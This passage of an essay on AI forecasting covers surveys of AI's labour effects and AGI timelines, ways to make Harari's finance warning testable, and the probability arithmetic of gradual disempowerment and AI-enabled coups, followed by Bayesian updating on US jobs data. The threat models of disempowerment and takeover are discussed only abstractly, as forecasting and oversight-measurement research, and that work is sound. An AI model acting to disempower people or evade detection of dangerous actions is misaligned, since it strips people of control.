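A survey can reduce the influence of one person's interests or blind spots. Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on the dangers of AI, paid for the research through a grant. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the monthly panel that answered the Millennium Prize question. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's newer forecasts.

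| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–26 | Yearly growth of the US economy | 2.5%, against official forecasts of about 2% |
| Economists, 2025–26 | Share of US adults in the labour force in 2050, if AI advances rapidly by 2030 | 55%, down from 62.6% in 2025 |
| Monthly panel's experts, 2025 | Change in US white-collar jobs by 2030 | Up 2%, against 6.8% if past trends continued |
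| Monthly panel's experts, spring 2026 | Year in which AGI arrives, if it does before 2100 | 2050 |
| Monthly panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

None of these groups expects most people to lose their jobs by 2030. A 2% rise in white-collar jobs would be slow growth, but that is very different from losing half of the entry-level ones.

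The economists are calm even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, almost the same as the AI experts did. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, which the economists gave a 14% chance, AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected unemployment of only about 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey (2026). They expected the labour force to shrink, and attributed about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050.

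The economists' main reason was that new technologies have usually taken decades to change the economy. They also mentioned shortages of power, chips and data centres. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but weaker ones for 2050. The survey counted AI as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. It is hard to see why employers would keep most of their clerks for twenty years after AI reached that point, so the economists must be relying heavily on new jobs, or on laws and customs that protect the old ones. They were also very unsure. In the rapid scenario, their 80% range for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 was 45.5% to 61%.

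The panel's AGI forecasts use a demanding definition. AI would have to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it will. If the other 20% is included, the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not is probably in the late 2050s.

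Small differences in wording can mislead both the people who run a survey and its readers. The institute asked experts what share of their panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. It first reported their answer, 23%, as the chance they gave of rapid progress by 2030. An expert who was nearly certain of that share would give the same answer as one who was just guessing. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake.

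These surveys may also be out of date. The latest one in the table closed in May 2026, four months before the Navier–Stokes result. Its experts and superforecasters expected AI to manage programming tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured a model at just over three hours.

### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

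People who follow AI closely have been changing their minds quickly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". He noted that developers were paying to teach models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or Excel, and argued that this would be pointless if AI that learned as people do were close. On 13 November 2026 he said he had changed his mind, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. He now thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and "possibly only a couple of months", as Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

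Two weeks later Patel published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which Ege Erdil was more cautious. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so his caution does not obviously serve his interests. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He too has moved his forecast earlier. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he thought automating remote work alone would take about thirty years.

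Patel and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest, because Patel's date is for what AI will be able to do, while Erdil's is for when it will do all the work. They mainly disagree about the next few years. Patel expects AI to speed up its own development soon, but Erdil thinks it probably won't do so fast enough to surpass everyone before 2029.

Other forecasters also brought their dates forward in November, after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz warned readers not to treat such forecasts as promises, and not to dismiss the forecasters if 2027 is uneventful. Even a perfectly judged median date should be too early half the time. The same caution applies to forecasters who seem to have been right, because one outcome can fit many forecasts. If AI has not surpassed every expert by 2029, Erdil's 20% will look sensible, but so would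 5% or 40%.

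## How can one prediction be tested step by step?

Forecasters can defend almost any prediction if nobody agreed beforehand on what would count against it. Harari's warning about finance is a good one to practise on because it is famous, alarming and hard to check.

### Making Harari's warning checkable

On Czech television, Harari predicted that in "10 or 20 years" people would understand finance no better than cows do. In an interview with The Economist, reported in Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he said it would take only ten.

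If "people" means most people, the prediction was true before AI. In May 2024 Harari told a conference of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, that perhaps 1% of the population really understood finance. He was worried that the number might fall to zero, so that no president or central banker understood it either, according to The Sociable's *AI in the Financial System Could Be 'The End of Democracy'*. But if "people" means everybody, one competent central banker would be enough to prove him wrong. A checkable version needs a group somewhere in between, a date, and a way to measure understanding. Here are three attempts:

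1. By the end of 2036, American, British and euro-area bank supervisors who spend a month on 100 randomly chosen decisions by large banks, without help from AI, will fail to explain most of them.
2. By the end of 2036, the ten largest American banks will give a wrong reason, or none, for most of the loans they refuse.
3. By the end of 2046, at least one G7 government will have ordered its banks to stop some kind of lending or trading, won in court, and found two years later that the banks were still doing at least half as much of it.

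Explaining a decision here means being able to predict how it would change if the facts were different. Suppose a bank says it refused a loan because the applicant had too much debt. An examiner can run the application again with less debt, and if the applicant's score doesn't improve, the bank's reason was wrong. HotNews' *Yuval Noah Harari* reports that Harari gave Vox a similar example, in which a bank refuses a customer a loan and cannot explain why.

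Somebody should also run these tests now. If supervisors can explain only 55 of the 100 decisions today, a fall to 45 by 2036 would make the first statement true even though little had changed.

The rewritten prediction leaves out much of the original. It covers banks but not courts or government offices, which Harari also expects AI to take over. Supervisors might explain every loan and still not see how millions of loans could combine to cause a crash. "Most" is an arbitrary threshold. Harari could also reasonably say that his "collective dementia" is about more than whether people can pass a test.

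According to HotNews, he also doesn't present the outcome as inevitable. If governments took his advice and banned loan decisions that nobody can explain, the second statement would probably turn out false, even if he was right about the danger. One solution is to add a condition, such as "if no such ban is in force".

One of Harari's claims can be tested almost as worded. In the Czech interview he agreed with Musk's prediction that there won't be any money in ten years, according to Business Today's *'There won't be money anymore'*. Anyone can check in 2036 whether shops still accept money.

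### Multiplying the links

Most predictions of disempowerment depend on several things happening, so one date and one measure aren't enough to test them. There are usually five steps, starting with AI that can do most paid work and ending with a loss of political power that people can't reverse. The probabilities below are only examples, and all five steps need the same deadline, such as 2060.

| Link | Probability if the links above it happen | Probability of getting this far | Final result if this link were certain |
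|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most paid work | 0.6 | 60% | 4.0% |
| Employers and governments use it that way | 0.5 | 30% | 4.8% |
| People lose their earned income | 0.4 | 12% | 6.0% |
| They then lose political influence | 0.4 | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| The loss cannot be undone | 0.5 | 2.4% | 4.8% |

The whole chain has a probability of 2.4%. Someone who gave each link a probability of 0.8 would get about 33%, nearly fourteen times as much, although the two sets of estimates might not seem to differ much on any single link.

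Making a link certain raises the result most where the link is weakest, which here means lost income and lost political influence. It is more useful, though, to vary each number across the range that reasonable people might give it. If informed people put the first link anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the result ranges only from 2.0% to 3.6%. If they put the loss of political influence anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, the result ranges from 0.6% to 4.8%. In that case, research on how governments treat people they don't need would be more useful than another test of what AI can do. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey similarly disagreed more about AI's effects than about its pace.

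The probability of each link has to be its chance of happening if the earlier links have already happened. Suppose that governments are weak in half of futures, and that people there have a 70% chance of losing their income and, independently, a 70% chance of losing political influence. In the other half, governments are strong and each of these independent chances is 10%. Across all futures, each loss has a 40% chance. Multiplying 40% by 40% gives 16%, but the true chance of both losses is 25%, because a future in which people have lost their income is probably one with a weak government. The probability of losing political influence after losing income is therefore 62.5% (25% divided by 40%), not 40%.

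The correction can also go the other way. People who lose their wages may organise and vote in larger numbers, which would make them less likely to lose their political influence.

### Adding a second route

People could also lose power without losing their jobs first, for example if a small group used AI to seize a government. Suppose this has a 3% chance of happening and lasting. If it is independent of the chain, the chance that at least one of them happens is

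1 − (1 − 0.024) × (1 − 0.03) = 5.3%.

The second route more than doubles the total, but the two routes are probably not independent. Jedlička points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and an AI-enabled coup would probably need much more progress too. If progress stalled, both would become less likely. The total would still be 3% even if the chain happened only in futures that also had a coup, and it could not be more than 5.4%.

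In October 2026 Sienicki and Sienicki published a more formal way of adding up the routes. They consider three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can't recover, and permanent disempowerment. Their formula for the chance of at least one of them is

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps cause. Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if C happens. To use invented numbers, if C has a 10% chance and Q is 80%, catastrophes contribute 2% (10% × 20%) to the probability of E. If gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe has a 3% chance, the total is 5%, so counting only catastrophes would leave out more than half of it.

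The formula also helps avoid a less obvious mistake, which is judging a safeguard by the recovery rate alone. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and that people recover from eight of those. A new safeguard prevents six of the eight recoverable catastrophes and one of the two permanent ones. Three catastrophes remain, and people recover from two. The recovery rate has fallen from 80% to 67%, even though the number of permanent losses has halved from two to one.

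Sienicki and Sienicki are clear about the limits of their work. The formula is true by definition, so it doesn't show how large the risk is, and they give no estimates. They represent people's influence over their future as a number from 0 to 1 but have no way to measure it. They also don't specify how to count influence that a few people hold and most don't, so a dictatorship could score high or low. Their total combines disempowerment with extinction and excludes any loss of power that people eventually reverse.

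Their most practical suggestion is to measure the probabilities of individual steps, such as how often people detect a dangerous action by an AI system in time, and how often they stop it after detecting it. For example, an office that uses AI to decide benefit claims could plant some wrong decisions and count how many its staff caught. That would measure a small part of the problem, although the results might not apply to more capable systems.

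### How the same arithmetic can mislead in opposite directions

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a risk look too small. People are rarely comfortable giving 95% to anything about the future, so they tend to choose moderate numbers. If each of five steps has a probability of 0.9 but a cautious forecaster gives each 0.8, the result is 33% when it should be 59%. With ten steps, it is 11% when it should be 35%. A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, although multiplying is fine if the probabilities are right.

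*Power-seeking AI and existential risk* summarises a well-known estimate of this type. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of several steps and estimated a roughly 5% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The change shows that the exact figure deserves little weight, though it doesn't prove that the original was too low.

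The result also depends on how the question is framed. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith framed his steps around avoiding a catastrophe, when he could have framed them around reaching a state in which one was extremely unlikely. The second framing can also be applied to political power. Suppose people keep their power only if elections stay fair, courts stay independent, governments tax AI, companies keep competing and experts can still check what AI systems do. If each has a probability of 0.8, people have only a 33% chance of keeping their power. Anyone using this list should check whether all five conditions are necessary, and anyone using the chain should check whether people could lose power in other ways.

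*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that listing many ways for something to happen can make a risk look too large, because slight overestimates add up. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 1% chance, the total is 10%. Someone who gives each route 5%, which still sounds modest, gets 50%. The essay notes that people seldom do this sum openly. They are more likely to say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to imagine a large number.

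A vivid story can have the same effect even when it describes only one route. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, so the second group gave the higher probability. That can't be right, because every future with both events includes the break in relations.

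Stories about AI can mislead in the same way. A detailed account of how a company replaces its staff, captures a regulator and buys an election may feel more convincing than the claim that people will lose influence, but each added detail makes the account less likely to be true. Harari's cows likewise make his prediction easier to remember without making it more likely.

### Updating on evidence

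New evidence should change a probability only to the extent that it is likelier if the prediction is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false).

The first three links of the example give a 12% chance, or odds of 12 to 88, that AI will take away most people's earned income. Three findings from the American labour market can help update these odds.

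Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. This counts only slightly against the prediction, because the losses might not have started or show up as unemployment. Morningstar reports that the median economist expects unemployment of 5% to 6% in 2030 whether AI advances slowly or rapidly. The probability of low unemployment might be 0.8 if the prediction is true and 0.9 if it is false.

Employers have also been hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, as one would expect early on if the prediction were true. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, add that raw government records show broadly the same pattern, but that their estimates depend more on how they set up the analysis once they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. Other things could also be holding back hiring. The Straits Times' *US economy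 unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports 7.7 million job openings in October, more than one for each unemployed person. Economists told Reuters that companies were not filling them because the workforce was shrinking and because AI and the war with Iran were adding to uncertainty about the future. Weak hiring of the young might have a probability of 0.6 if the prediction is true and 0.3 if it is false.

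But graduates looking for their first job have not fared noticeably worse. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in the summer of 2026. This group's unemployment rate is usually nearly two points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so the economists compared the 2026 rate with those of earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result. This result might have a probability of 0.6 if the prediction is true and 0.8 if it is false.

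| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Probability of the prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 12% |
| Low unemployment | 0.8 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Weak hiring of young workers in exposed jobs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 20% |
| No spike in graduate unemployment | 0.6 | 0.8 | 15% |

If the later links stay the same, the probability of the whole chain rises from 2.4% to 3.1%. Someone who thinks interest rates and remote work explain most of the weak hiring might put the probability of weak hiring at 0.5 even if the prediction is false, and would end up at 10% instead of 15%. Both answers are close to the original 12%, so these findings shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

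It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Ten newspaper articles about one set of payroll records are one piece of evidence, and anyone who had already heard about the weak hiring when choosing the 12% shouldn't use it again. The findings also overlap, so each probability has to take the earlier findings into account.

Stronger evidence would be hard to explain unless the prediction were true. For example, unemployment could rise above 10% while profits and output grew quickly. If the probability of this is 0.3 when the prediction is true and 0.01 when it is false, observing it would raise the prediction's probability from 12% to 80%.

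### What to watch

People should choose their indicators and the levels that matter in advance, or they will be tempted to change them later. They should also wait for the data to be revised. The government first estimated that American employers had added 60,000 jobs in September 2026 and later cut the figure to 3,000, according to IBTimes UK.

Some useful figures come out regularly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll findings every month. The share of adults in the labour force is also useful, because the economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected it to fall to 59.1% by 2030 if AI advanced rapidly. Retirement also lowers this share, so a fall would be stronger evidence of AI's effect if it also appeared among people in their thirties and forties.

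No indicator can directly show that a loss is permanent. The best available substitute is to check whether institutions could still manage without their AI systems. The levels in this table are judgments, and no single level would prove a link.

| Link | Indicator | Data source | Latest figure | Level that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most paid work | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete alone | OpenAI's research reports | 46% in October 2026 | 90%, with similar results in other occupations |
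| Employers use it that way | Employment gap between more and less exposed jobs | Stanford Digital Economy Lab | 19% at ages 22–25; no comparable gap for experienced workers | 10% among workers over 40 |
| People lose their earned income | Share of adults in the labour force | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 61.8% in November 2026 | Below 59% by 2030 |
| People lose their earned income | Labour share of business output | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 | Below 48% by 2031 |
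| They lose political influence | Binding national AI laws that the largest AI companies opposed | Congressional records, compared with opinion polls | Main national safety commitments are voluntary | None by 2033, despite steady majority support |
| They lose political influence | Corporate taxes as a share of government revenue | OECD revenue statistics | 11.5% on average in 2022 | A third, mostly from a few AI companies |
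| The loss cannot be undone | Public services that can run for a month without their AI systems | National audit offices, if they ran such exercises | No regular figures | Most fail, and keep failing after serious attempts to fix them |
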